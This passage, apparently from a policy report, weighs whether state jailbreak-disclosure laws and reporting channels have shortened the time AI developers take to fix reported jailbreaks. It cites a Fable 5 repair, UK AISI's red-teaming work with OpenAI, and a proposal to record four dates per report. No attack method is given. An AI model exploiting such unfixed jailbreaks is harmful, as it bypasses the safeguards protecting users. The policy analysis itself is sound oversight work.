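The evidence doesn't show that any of these laws or channels has shortened the time to a fix. Most are too new to have done so. New York's law hasn't taken effect, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Both states will publish annual summaries of the incidents reported to them, starting in 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois. These will cover incidents serious enough to report and needn't include how long a company took to block a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no repair times from before and after any programme opened,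 and they argue that the secrecy agreements keep the public and policymakers from seeing how quickly companies respond.

The clearest dated example of a repair is the fix for Fable 5, which Anthropic announced 18 days after the government's order. That interval is poor evidence of how well disclosure rules work, because Amazon had reached Anthropic directly, none of the laws described here was involved, and Anthropic's most valuable product was offline until the government was satisfied. Few researchers who report a jailbreak can apply that kind of pressure. Anthropic has since promised to have staff watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which should at least get reports read sooner.

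The best-documented cycle of finding and fixing failures, UK AISI's work with OpenAI in the summer of 2025, was voluntary. UK AISI had expert staff and unusual access, and OpenAI's engineers acted on its reports. A statute can more easily require such access than the willingness to act. Companies may also cooperate more readily to avoid regulation, so the laws could be having an effect that nobody can measure yet.

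Measuring whether reported jailbreaks get fixed would take only four dates for each one: when someone reported it, when the developer confirmed it, when a fix went live, and when an outside tester found that the fix worked. The AI Office has been able to demand information from developers since August 2026, so it could start by requesting these dates.
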